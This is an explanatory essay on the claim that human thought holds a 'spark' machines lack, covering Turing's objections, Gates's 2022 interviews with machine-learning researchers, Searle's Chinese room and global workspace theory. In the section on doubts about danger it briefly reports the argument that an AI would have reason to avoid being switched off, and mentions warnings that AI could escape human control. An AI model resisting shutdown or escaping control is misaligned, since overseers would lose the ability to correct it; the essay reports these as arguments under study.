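# The "Human Spark" Objection to Artificial General Intelligence

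## What does the human spark objection claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they aim to build one, and some researchers warn that such a system could escape human control. The human spark objection to both the aim and the warning is that human thought contains something no machine can have, so AGI is impossible or its dangers are not real.

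People rarely state the objection as a full argument in conversation. A researcher asked whether machines will ever match people might say that a computer only shuffles numbers, that people have something no one can program, and that talk of machines taking over is therefore science fiction. Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, heard parts of this argument in interviews with machine-learning researchers. Some said that humans, or human biology, are special and that true artificial intelligence is not possible. Others pointed to creativity or to machines' lack of a body, and a number wanted to talk about consciousness.

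### The three premises

The reasoning is easier to test with a letter, X, standing for whatever the speaker thinks machines lack:

1. Human thought contains some property X.
2. No machine can have X.
3. Without X a machine cannot be generally intelligent (3a), or cannot be dangerous (3b).

Premises 2 and 3a together entail that no machine can be generally intelligent, and premises 2 and 3b entail that no machine can be dangerous. Both arguments are valid, so a critic has to reject a premise, and rejecting one is enough. The critic can argue against premise 2 that some machine could have X, or against premise 3 that a machine could be generally intelligent or dangerous without it. The conclusions follow without premise 1, but the case for premise 3 depends on it. People are generally intelligent and can be dangerous. If human thought contained no X, people would show that neither requires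 X, and there would be no reason left to think that a machine needed it.

Moderate doubts about the premises also add up. If someone considers premises 2 and 3a independent and gives each a probability of 80 percent, this argument supports only 64 percent confidence in the conclusion. Refuting the argument does not show that AGI is coming, because it might stay out of reach for reasons unrelated to a spark.

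Premises 3a and 3b need separate treatment because a person can accept one and reject the other. In the discussion under *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the poster maintained that current AI lacks the cognition that planning and creativity require, but called this "to a large extent orthogonal" to when AI systems will be able to destroy us. Getting from 3a to 3b requires the further assumption that only a generally intelligent machine could do great harm.

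Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, reject premise 3 altogether. They say in *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that what matters is whether machines become able to "predict and steer the world", by whatever means. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, supposes that AI comes to do just about any task as well as people can, and asks whether anything about humans is still special. A person could answer yes, and so accept premise 1, but still reject the objection because they think premise 3a is false.

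The definition of AGI matters here too. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* notes that experts have not agreed on one. The kinds of definition it lists from a 2023 Google DeepMind paper include both "human-level performance on cognitive tasks" and systems "possessing consciousness". If AGI must be conscious by definition, 3a is true by definition too, and we learn nothing about which jobs a machine could do. If AGI is instead defined by the intellectual work it can do, 3a is a claim about the world that could turn out to be false.

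### What the spark might be

Consciousness is the candidate for the human spark that tends to include the others. Here it means phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. A smoke detector registers smoke, but presumably there is nothing it is like to be one. Little about consciousness can be taken for granted. When Jennifer Prendki, a quantum physicist who went into AI, complained on a podcast from The Transmitter (2025) that many AI researchers do not understand what consciousness is, the host, Paul Middlebrooks, replied that no one does.

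The oldest candidate is a soul. Other people name understanding, meaning a grasp of what words are about rather than skill in arranging them. Others name creativity. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Scarfe and Budd, 2026) argues that intelligent reasoning needs creativity, which is premise 3a with creativity as X. Another candidate is the agency of living things. An organism has to keep itself alive, and on this view only a being with that much at stake has purposes of its own. Some logicians and physicists have proposed insight into mathematical truth, the ability to see that a statement is true where no fixed set of rules would prove it.

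Each of these candidates makes a different part of the argument hard to defend. Few people deny that humans are conscious, so consciousness makes premise 1 easy to defend, but it is much less obvious that intellectual work requires experience (premise 3a). Creativity is easier to defend as a requirement, since an intelligence that never had a new idea would hardly count as general, but people can test whether machines can have new ideas. With mathematical insight, the dispute starts at premise 1, because it is unclear that people have an insight that goes beyond all rules. A candidate that makes one premise easier to defend tends to make another harder, so a speaker who switches candidates mid-argument can make the objection look stronger than any single version of it.

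Much of the disagreement also depends on two general views about minds, physicalism and functionalism. Physicalism is the view that everything, including minds, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. It rules out a soul that exists apart from the body, but not other kinds of spark. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is roughly the state that bodily damage causes and that leads to wincing, complaint and avoidance. If functionalism is right and a machine can reproduce the right pattern of causes and effects, the machine can have the mental state too, and premise 2 fails for any mental X.

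A physicalist can still resist that conclusion. Biological naturalism holds that consciousness is physical but depends on properties of living tissue that running a program does not supply. The common comparison with vitalism, the old belief in a special life-force, therefore answers only part of the objection. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical* notes that people credited living things with a "vital essence" until they understood biochemistry, and adds that the human brain proves that physical matter can implement higher intelligence. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the mind is something beyond matter, but a biological naturalist already agrees that the brain is physical and questions whether a computer is the right kind of physical thing.

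### Three strengths of "no machine can"

Premise 2 comes in versions that differ a great deal in how much they forbid.

**No artefact could have X.** On this version, even a brain assembled cell by cell in a laboratory would lack X. X would have to be something that the physical arrangement does not guarantee, such as a soul that God grants or withholds. Few arguments from biology or logic support a claim this strong.

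**No digital computer could have X.** This claim allows that some other artefact might, such as one that engineers grew from living cells. It depends on what is *computable*. A task is computable if someone could work it out by a step-by-step procedure that a digital computer could follow. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) explained the idea by describing the clerks then called computers, who worked with unlimited paper and a rule book they had no authority to depart from. He also showed that a digital computer with enough storage and a suitable program can mimic any other, though perhaps more slowly. So if X is out of reach for one of them in principle, a better chip will not help. If everything a brain does is computable, a big enough digital computer could reproduce at least its behaviour. Functionalists and biological naturalists disagree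 about whether reproducing the behaviour would also produce the experience.

**No one could build a machine with X in practice.** The task might be too complicated, or it might require knowledge that nobody will ever have. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed believed that AGI would have to wait until science fully understood the brain. Others found it very weird to imagine something as smart as humans making something smarter. Gates answered doubters about creativity by pointing out that evolution made humans without understanding anything, and the same answer applies here. Turing wanted "machine" to include devices that work even though their makers, having used a largely experimental method, cannot satisfactorily describe how. Today's neural networks fit that description well, because engineers choose a training procedure and the network's abilities emerge from it in ways they only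 partly understand. Neither reply shows that building a machine with X is feasible, but both count against the idea that builders must first understand what they build. The evolution reply does not answer the version about digital computers, however, because evolution worked in living tissue.

An argument can only support a conclusion as strong as its version of premise 2. Evidence that artificial general intelligence is hard to build supports the claim that it won't be built soon, though people often take it to show that it will never be built.

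### The current-methods claim

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two of the best-known critics of today's AI, do not make the spark objection. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that large language models (systems that learn to predict text) will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack a working model of the physical world. He wants to build machines that learn one. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that more data and computing power will give neural networks reliable reasoning, and has long favoured combining them with explicit symbols and rules. The World Science Festival billed his conversation with the physicist Brian Greene as covering what it would take "to build something that genuinely reasons like a human being", a question that makes little sense for someone who thinks no one can build it.

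Both men claim that today's techniques will not reach AGI, though some machine might. This current-methods claim does not include premise 2. They say that a particular kind of system lacks something, and each proposes a way to supply it.

Reports of expert opinion can blur the difference between doubting current methods and believing in a human spark. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 percent of respondents rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up existing systems would produce AGI. The question concerned only existing systems, so the figure doesn't show how many respondents believe in a spark. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* quotes a New York Times passage reporting that many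 scientists think AGI needs a new idea beyond present neural networks, but that the idea "could arrive tomorrow" and would then take years to develop.

In a similar example from Gates's project, *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* (2022), a computational neuroscientist calls general AI very unlikely with present technologies and puts it at least 50 years away. The interviewee expects it to require better hardware and "embodied agents", systems that perceive and learn while they act. The interviewee likes the idea of creating such systems and hopes to be contributing to it, though a brief version of the remark about embodiment could be mistaken for a claim that only living bodies think.

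The two claims also depend on different evidence. A new model that does what critics thought language models could not do weakens the current-methods claim, but may not sway someone who thinks that X is consciousness. If language models stall, that will support LeCun and Marcus, but it will have no bearing on whether a different machine could succeed.

Another objection that is easy to confuse with the spark objection is that "general intelligence" is a muddled concept. The philosopher Shannon Vallor urges scientists to drop it, as chemists once dropped phlogiston, and to ask instead which capabilities people and the planet need. LeCun also has doubts about the term. If they are right, there is no good answer to when AGI will arrive, but one can still ask which tasks a machine could do and how much harm it could cause.

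### Turing's list

Most of the forms the objection takes today had been written down by 1950. In his paper that year, Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether any *imaginable* digital computer could do well at this, rather than whether the computers of his day could. His question therefore concerned the version of premise 2 about digital computers, not the current-methods claim. His friend Robin Gandy said that Turing meant the paper less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to make people take the possibility of thinking machines seriously. Much of the paper consists of replies to nine objections.

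| Objection, in Turing's terms | What it claims | Where it stands today |
|---|---|---|
| Theological | Thinking belongs to an immortal soul, which machines lack | Still a religious belief, rare in technical debate |
| "Heads in the sand" | Thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope they are impossible | More a motive than an argument |
| Mathematical | Logic sets limits on machines that do not bind minds | Alive, in arguments from Gödel's theorem |
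| Consciousness | A machine that feels nothing does not think | Alive and central |
| Various disabilities | A machine will never do X | Alive, with a changing list of Xs |
| Lady Lovelace's | A machine originates nothing | Alive, as the argument from creativity |
| Continuity in the nervous system | The brain does not work in discrete steps, so a digital machine cannot mimic it | Partly alive, inside arguments from biology |
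| Informality of behaviour | No rule book covers all human conduct, so people are not machines | Weaker, since AI systems now learn from examples |
| Extrasensory perception | People have telepathy and machines do not | Gone |

Turing answered the theological objection in theological terms. He argued that saying God could not give a soul to a machine limits God's power, and that people who build thinking machines would no more usurp that power than parents do when they have children. This argument challenges the claim that a machine could not have a soul, but it does little against the belief that God has not given a machine one and will not.

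Turing's reply on continuity depends on the imitation game. He imagined a digital computer impersonating a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. The computer could not predict the analyser's exact output, but when asked for the value of pi, it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two apart. This is convincing as a point about behaviour, but it does not answer someone who thinks that experience depends on the continuous process itself.

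In reply to the argument from informality, Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from natural laws of behaviour, such as that a man squeaks when pinched. People clearly lack a complete set of rules of conduct, but they may still be subject to laws of behaviour, and failing to find those laws would prove little. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from its earlier ones. He also called the argument from telepathy quite a strong one and suggested putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room". He believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, but it has not held up.

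The fifth objection on Turing's list has aged best. He phrased it as "you will never be able to make one to do X", with examples of X ranging from having a sense of humour and telling right from wrong to enjoying strawberries and cream. He observed that people offered no support for such statements, and guessed that they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, all ugly and each good for one narrow purpose. The equivalent mistake today is to treat evidence about current methods as evidence about every possible machine.

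These replies remove reasons for thinking that a machine cannot think, but they do not prove that it can. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

### How "creative" changes its meaning

Turing also suspected that many claims about what machines cannot do were the argument from consciousness in disguise. He wrote that if someone describes how a machine could do the thing, the critic will find the method "rather base". A present-day example is the claim that a machine cannot be creative, so there will never be an AI chief executive. The job is a natural test, and Gates used nearly the same terms when asking researchers about AGI, describing it as AI "with the cognitive capacities to be a CEO".

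Here X is creativity. Premise 1 is true, since people are creative in any sense of the word. Critics challenge premise 2 by pointing to a machine that has written a good tune or found a chess move no one expected. Defenders usually reply that this is not *real* creativity, because the machine felt nothing and meant nothing by it. This reply changes the meaning of "creative" to something like "acting from felt experience and intention". In that sense, premise 2 is a serious position that many philosophers would defend.

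Premise 3a must then use "creative" in the same sense, so it claims that nobody can run a company without felt experience behind their ideas. But people think a chief executive needs creativity because the job calls for spotting a product that no one sells yet, or settling a dispute on terms that neither side had considered. Here "creative" means "able to come up with new and useful ideas", and a board judges those ideas by their results. So premise 3a is plausible under a different meaning of "creative" from the one that made premise 2 plausible.

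The speaker can fix the argument by using one meaning of "creativity" throughout. If creativity is the ability to produce new and useful ideas, then premise 2 is a prediction about what machines can produce, and a machine that produces such ideas refutes it. If creativity is the felt kind, the speaker has to explain why producing useful ideas requires the feeling. Such an explanation may exist, but the word "creative" does not provide it. Turing encountered the same shift in meaning when he reported that machines often surprised him. He expected his critic to reply that the surprise came from some "creative mental act" of his own and reflected no credit on the machine, which he said "leads us back to the argument from consciousness".

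The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. The law or shareholders might require a human. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* expected general AI to come one day but did not want to see a CEO AI. That view is about what people should do with such a machine, and it assumes that someone could build one.

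## How many AI researchers hold it, and what do they say?

The most detailed evidence on how many researchers make the spark objection comes from Gates's interviews with 97 people, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for a date or a probability, so respondents who think AGI is impossible can't explain why. Gates could hear their reasons, and argued with many of them. The interviews took place in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when GPT-3 was the usual example of an impressive language model. Some of the researchers would probably answer differently now.

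### The interviews

Five of the 97 interviewees were recommended by outside sources. The other 92 had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and were selected at random, according to the project's overview page, *Interviews*. Random selection does not guarantee a representative sample of opinions, because people choose whether to answer an email. Gates at least left the risks of advanced AI out of the first message, to avoid attracting mainly people who already worried about them.

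Of the 97 people interviewed, 87 were men and 57 worked in the United States. Their average age was about 31, and they included 38 PhD students but only three full professors. If senior researchers or researchers in China see the matter differently, these interviews would hardly show it.

Gates gave a short speech before asking about AGI. In the version preserved in *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, Gates describes a system able to replace all current jobs, "whether or not we choose to have those jobs replaced", and says that ten years of progress in neural networks might continue until it leads to such systems or might hit a ceiling that calls for a new approach. Gates then asks whether such systems will ever exist, "regardless of how we get there", and if so when. This wording is useful here because someone who thinks only that today's methods will fail can still answer yes, so a "no"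 is a stronger claim than that current methods will fail.

| What the person said about AGI | People | Share of the 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it will happen | 64 | 66% |
| Both, at different points in the conversation | 9 | 9% |
| Only that it will not happen | 21 | 22% |
| Neither | 3 | 3% |

At some point, 73 people said that AGI will happen and 30 said that it will not. The share of "never" answers is 22 percent without the nine people who said both, and 31 percent with them. Even in a random sample of this size, a result of 22 percent would be consistent with a true share of about 15 to 31 percent.

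Each of the nine also gave a date for AGI. Four put it more than 200 years away, three put it 50 to 200 years away, and two expected it within 50 years. In the four cases that the project's analysts checked, the date came later in the conversation than "never", which suggests that "never" was a first reaction and not a settled view. Gates had usually been arguing with them by then, so some may have changed their minds and others may just have been polite.

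Many researchers who believed in AGI did not expect it soon. Of the 73 who said it will happen, 32 percent put it within 50 years, 40 percent put it 50 to 200 years away, and 18 percent put it later still, while 28 percent gave a very wide range (some gave more than one answer). A researcher who expects AGI in 300 years and one who thinks it impossible may both dismiss the subject as science fiction in conversation, so estimates of the number of spark believers based on such conversations will be too high.

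### Why some said never

The people who thought AGI would never come most often explained that they could not see it happening on the basis of current progress. This reason extends the current-methods claim to all future methods, and it has nothing to do with human uniqueness. A person can hold it while thinking that the brain is an ordinary machine that engineers are bad at copying.

Some respondents gave Gates another reason, that people would see the danger and shut the work down if researchers got close to AGI. Gates doubted that humans are good at stopping something with so much money and power behind it. The respondents' prediction is about politics and assumes that AGI is possible, so counting it as support for the spark objection would be a mistake.

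The arguments from human specialness, human biology and creativity belong to the spark objection, but the argument from embodiment may not. Some respondents thought that AGI would need robotics, perhaps even robots that grew up in circumstances like a human child's. Taken literally, this describes a machine that someone could try to build, so it doesn't imply that machines permanently lack something. It becomes a spark argument only if the respondent adds that no robot body would be enough.

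If the tags are right, at most 30 of the 97 interviewees could have argued from a spark that AGI is impossible, because only 30 ever said that it would not happen. Some of those 30 had other reasons. Among the people who said "never", no single spark argument was as common as the argument from current progress, though the spark arguments combined might have been more common, since one person could give several reasons. The share who made a spark argument against AGI was therefore below 31 percent, and probably well below it.

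Consciousness is the hardest candidate to count. Some respondents wanted to talk about it, but Gates tried to steer them to other subjects, reasoning that AI could be dangerous without being conscious. This made sense in a study of attitudes to risk, since philosophy of mind could easily take up an hour. But as a result, the interviews probably under-record the spark argument that matters most to philosophers.

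The tag on *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* leaves out much of the reasoning of the interviewee, a computational neuroscientist. The interviewee wants embodied agents and circuits whose units behave a little like neurons, but for engineering reasons. Rapid growth proves little, the interviewee says, because "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential", so a curve that is about to level off can look at first like one that will keep climbing. The interviewee also says that researchers do not understand what their networks have learned, and gives the example of adversarial images, which are altered so that a network gives a bizarre answer although a person would see nothing odd. In the interviewee's view, companies pay for small gains on benchmarks and not for understanding, and the field will get badly stuck when those gains run out.

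None of this implies that machines are inherently limited. The interviewee even says some forms of general AI might be "not all that different from an ordinary person", which is nearly the opposite of the spark objection.

### Why some doubted the danger

The spark objection also concludes that advanced AI cannot be dangerous, and Gates put two arguments about danger to the interviewees. The first, the alignment problem, is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second concerns instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any aim. For example, a system will achieve almost any aim better if nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody designed it to preserve itself.

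Of the 97 people interviewed, 55 accepted the alignment argument at some point in the interview, and 40 rejected it without ever accepting it. For the argument from instrumental goals, the figures were 55 and 36. *Interviews* lists several common objections to the alignment argument, namely that developers will solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that testing will catch failures, that designers will not choose such an objective, that alignment need not be perfect, and that humans have alignment problems of their own. Those who rejected the argument from instrumental goals mostly said that designers would avoid creating such incentives or that humans or other AI systems would keep watch.

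Any of these objections could be wrong, but none depends on machines lacking a human quality. In several, the machine is very capable and people would still keep it under control. Gates did hear one response to the shutdown argument that fits premise 3b, that AI will not become conscious, but it is not among the most common. Seventeen people said that misuse of AI by humans was the bigger problem, and eleven thought AGI less dangerous than other large-scale threats. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and Gates thought that this had influenced some of the comparisons.

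People who said that AGI will never happen were less likely to accept either argument about danger. The correlations were modest, at about 0.28 for the alignment argument and 0.27 for the instrumental goals argument. Nearly everyone who accepted an argument expected AGI to arrive eventually, but so did many people who rejected the arguments. Most of those who rejected them therefore cannot have done so because they thought AGI was impossible.

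None of the eight interviewees who described their work as neuroscience or cognitive science, and none of the five who described theirs as robotics, said only that AGI will not happen. This would count against the idea that people who study brains and bodies closely come to see what machines lack. But the groups are tiny, and the pattern disappears when the same people are sorted by their websites and Google Scholar profiles. In that grouping, computer-vision researchers were more likely than others to say "never", but the analysts compared so many groups that a few differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

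### How far to trust the numbers

These counts come from interviews that were sorted into categories, mostly by one person who had not conducted them. Gates helped and made occasional corrections but did not systematically check the results. When deciding whether a vague remark meant "it won't happen", the tagger could see what the same interviewee had said about danger, which could create or strengthen correlations between answers on the two topics.

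The interviews also varied because Gates left out some questions when time ran short or a participant seemed uninterested. This has little effect on the main result, since 96 of the 97 participants gave some answer about whether AGI would happen. It matters more for later questions, because Gates was less likely to ask people who said "never" whether they would work on alignment, to spare them frustration. The interviews therefore contain less information about the people who might hold the spark objection.

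*Interviews* reports that 83 of the researchers agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts, which would allow a better count. Two readers who did not know the purpose of the exercise could separately mark each claim in them that no machine could have some human quality, then compare their results. The count would still measure opinion in early 2022, and the interviews themselves seem to have changed some of the researchers' opinions. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 people who replied to a follow-up email said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

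### What other surveys measured

The 22 percent in Gates's interviews is consistent with the 76 percent in the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The survey measured agreement with the current-methods claim among 475 respondents, and most of Gates's interviewees could have agreed with that claim while still expecting AGI one day.

Two older polls did offer "never" as an answer. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College to mark fifty years of AI research, a questionnaire asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. About two in five respondents chose "never". In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the AAAI, established researchers honoured by the association, when superintelligence would arrive. A quarter of the 80 who replied chose "never".

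The figures of 41, 25 and 22 percent can't be read as a decline in scepticism because the questions were too different. "Every other aspect of human intelligence" may make a respondent think of humour, love or inner experience. Etzioni defined superintelligence as being much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, so a person could expect machines to equal people and still answer "never". Gates asked about the ability to do jobs. The polls also drew on different groups, and one included only 80 people. In all three, a large minority answered "never", but neither of the two older polls asked for reasons.

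Surveys that ask for dates are worse at revealing this minority. Gates cites one by Grace and colleagues, who in 2016 asked machine-learning researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate among the 352 respondents was a 50% chance within about 45 years. If a fifth of them had thought it impossible, the median would have been somewhat later, but it would still have been a date, and readers could not have told from it that those respondents existed.

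Other researchers have asked about consciousness directly, which is closer to premise 2. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 70 percent chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2100 and a 10 percent chance that they would never exist. Philosophers are more divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 39 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, about 27 percent rejected it or leaned against it, and most of the rest were undecided.

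These results count against the idea that AI researchers as a group think machines can't be conscious. The typical researcher in Dreksler's survey thought machines were more likely than not to have experiences within the century. However, the results are not evidence for or against premise 3.

Researchers' opinions about danger also don't show whether they hold the objection. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* puts concern about existential risk at only 3 percent, about the same in universities as in industry, although a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The researchers surveyed tended to regard AI as a normal technology and to worry about who uses it and what harm follows, which they could do without having any view on whether a machine could think.

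Some AI researchers therefore rely on the spark objection, and in a field of many thousands even a small share would be a lot of people. The evidence does not show that most researchers hold it, or that it is the usual reason for doubting AGI. In the one study here that recorded reasons, the usual reason was the state of the technology. None of these surveys asked the same researchers about premises 2 and 3, so any exact percentage for the spark objection is a guess.

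## Does thinking require consciousness or real understanding?

The best-known philosophical argument that computers lack something essential to thought is about understanding. The American philosopher John Searle (1980) made it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

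His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale University that answered questions about stories. People told that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying can infer that he did not eat it. Schank's program could make similar inferences about restaurant stories, and supporters of strong AI took this to mean that it understood them.

### The Chinese room

Searle tested the claim by imagining himself doing the computer's job. He knows no Chinese and is alone in a locked room.

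1. People outside send in a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is only squiggles.
2. They send in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules because they pick out symbols by shape alone.
3. They send in a third batch, with more English rules about which Chinese symbols to send back in response to which shapes.
4. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he sends back answers, and the English rules the program.
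5. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle still does not understand a word of Chinese. He does everything a computer would do to run the program, so he concludes that the program does not give a computer any understanding either. For comparison, he imagines also answering questions in English, which he does by knowing what the words mean.

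The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a later statement by Searle that has three premises. The first is that programs are purely syntactic, meaning they consist of rules for handling symbols by their form. The second is that minds have semantic contents, so thoughts are about things. The third is that syntax by itself is not enough for semantics. Searle concludes that running a program is not by itself enough for a mind.

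The room is meant to support the premise that syntax is not enough. Because a person could follow the steps of any program without learning what its symbols mean, the argument covers programs that nobody has written yet. It also covers today's neural networks, since a person with enough time could do their arithmetic with pencil and paper. This scope makes the argument quite different from the current-methods claim.

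### Three replies

Searle presented the argument to AI researchers before he published it, and he answered their most common replies. The systems reply, which came from Berkeley, is that Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised everything and did the work mentally, he would contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese.

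Some defenders of the reply then said that Searle's head would hold two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle thought the two were nothing alike. In English he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but in Chinese he knows only which squiggle to write after which. He added that if turning inputs into outputs by following a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

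This answer assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, no process inside him does either. Turing's "paper machine", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes that less certain. In it, a person who may not know chess produces moves by following written instructions. If that person memorised the instructions, they might play well and still be unable to say what a bishop is. Searle would reply that playing well is not understanding. But his own answer comes close to assuming that the system can't understand, even though he accused his critics of assuming that it must.

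Intuitions about a clerk with a rule book may also be a poor guide to a process as large as a language model's, which is far outside ordinary experience. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, a person working by hand would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first. Searle could still insist that no amount of arithmetic produces meaning.

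In the robot reply, from Yale, the computer is inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it perceives and acts. Searle pointed out that this gives up the claim that handling symbols is enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and sees only more squiggles. The first point succeeds against strong AI. The second is weaker, because people who think symbols get their meaning from causal links to the world don't think a component inside the robot has to know about those links.

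Researchers at Berkeley and MIT proposed the brain simulator reply to Searle's Chinese room argument. Suppose a program simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If the machine does not understand the story, it is hard to see how the speaker does. Searle responded by imagining a man who follows instructions for opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. Each connection stands for a synapse, and the Chinese answer comes out at the end. In Searle's view, neither the man nor the pipes nor the two together understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

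Searle does not say what that causal power is or how anyone could detect it. If the pattern of neural firing determines everything the speaker says, a perfect simulation would give the same answers, including a sincere-sounding claim to understand Chinese. Understanding would then make no difference that anyone else could observe. Searle could accept this, since he thinks behaviour is a poor test of understanding, but it makes understanding in his sense an unlikely requirement for any particular job.

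### What Searle concedes

Searle concludes that nothing could understand *solely* because it runs the right program, which is a weaker claim than that no digital computer could understand. He says that a machine can obviously think, because people are such machines. He allows that an artificial nervous system might think too, perhaps even one with a different chemistry, and compares this to the empirical question of whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. The version of premise 2 about digital computers also requires that computer hardware lack whatever power the brain has. Biological naturalists argue for something like this, but the Chinese room argument does not support it, because it does not cover what hardware can do apart from the program.

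More important here, Searle concedes that the room performs well, calling its answers in Chinese and his own answers in English "equally good". He has to, because if the Chinese answers were worse, critics could blame a bad program. A company could use the room to write to its Chinese customers and have no reason to complain about the results. The argument therefore bears on premise 2 and gives no support to 3a, the premise that a machine cannot be generally intelligent without X. Searle's 2014 argument that computers pose no threat concerns premise 3b and needs its own defence.

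People who cite Searle's room as evidence that machines can't do intellectual work are relying on an argument that assumes machines can, at least when answering questions. They could instead argue that no rule book could produce such good answers without understanding. That would support 3a, but it would also mean that the room could not exist.

Understanding and consciousness may also be separable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle later described his conclusion in terms of consciousness, though his 1980 argument does not directly support that shift. Someone who rejects the link he draws between the two could think that a program might create understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog but understand no language.

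### Does consciousness do any work?

A defender of 3a could argue that consciousness has a function in thinking, so a system without it would fail at some kinds of thinking. The best-developed basis for this argument is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars originated. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, for vision, speech, movement and so on, that work in parallel and without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the processors. They can then work together on a task that none could do alone.

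In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss how far global workspace theory applies to machines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited these comments on a paper by its own researchers. In the first commentary, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe several tasks that they say people can do only with conscious access.

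One task uses short sequences of sounds, such as four identical tones and then a different one. The brain can track which sound usually follows which even in sleep or coma, but predicting from the pattern of the whole sequence depends on consciousness. In a second task, people learn that one stimulus predicts another. They can learn this without awareness if the two overlap, but not if a gap of a second or two separates them. In a third, people must avoid their automatic response.

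These results make a serious case for 3a. General intelligence surely requires holding information over time, using it in new combinations and overriding habits. If people can do these things only with information they are conscious of, perhaps a machine without consciousness could not do them.

Blindsight is one test of that case. People with this condition have lost sight in part of their visual field through brain damage. They report seeing nothing there, yet they can guess where an object is more often than chance. Healthy brains also recognise faces, parse sentences and keep the body upright without awareness. So much intelligent-looking processing needs no conscious access. But this does not refute the workspace theorists, who expect routine processing to be unconscious. They also argue that blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision, citing a 2008 paper by Persaud and Cowey that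 used an exclusion task, in which people must avoid a response.

The harder problem is knowing what such experiments measure, because researchers usually find out what a person is conscious of by asking. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. The experiments show that access accompanies flexible thought in people, but not that such thought depends on the feeling rather than on the broadcasting of information that comes with it.

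A functionalist can therefore reply that any mechanism thinking depends on can be built. Workspace theory can't support both premise 2 and premise 3a. If consciousness is just the broadcasting, as Dehaene and Naccache believe, a machine with the right kind of workspace would be conscious and premise 2 would fail. If experience is something more than broadcasting, evidence that broadcasting is useful isn't evidence that experience is useful, and 3a loses its support.

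The only way to defend the objection is to claim that experience does something no unconscious mechanism could do. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this claim in *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They accept that experience may be a crucial part of human intelligence, perhaps in how people reflect on their own reasoning, but doubt that it is the only way to perform that function. Different mechanisms can produce the same result, as when fireflies make light with their own chemistry and deep-sea anglerfish use glowing bacteria. Similarly, a human arm needs blood to work, but a robot arm does not.

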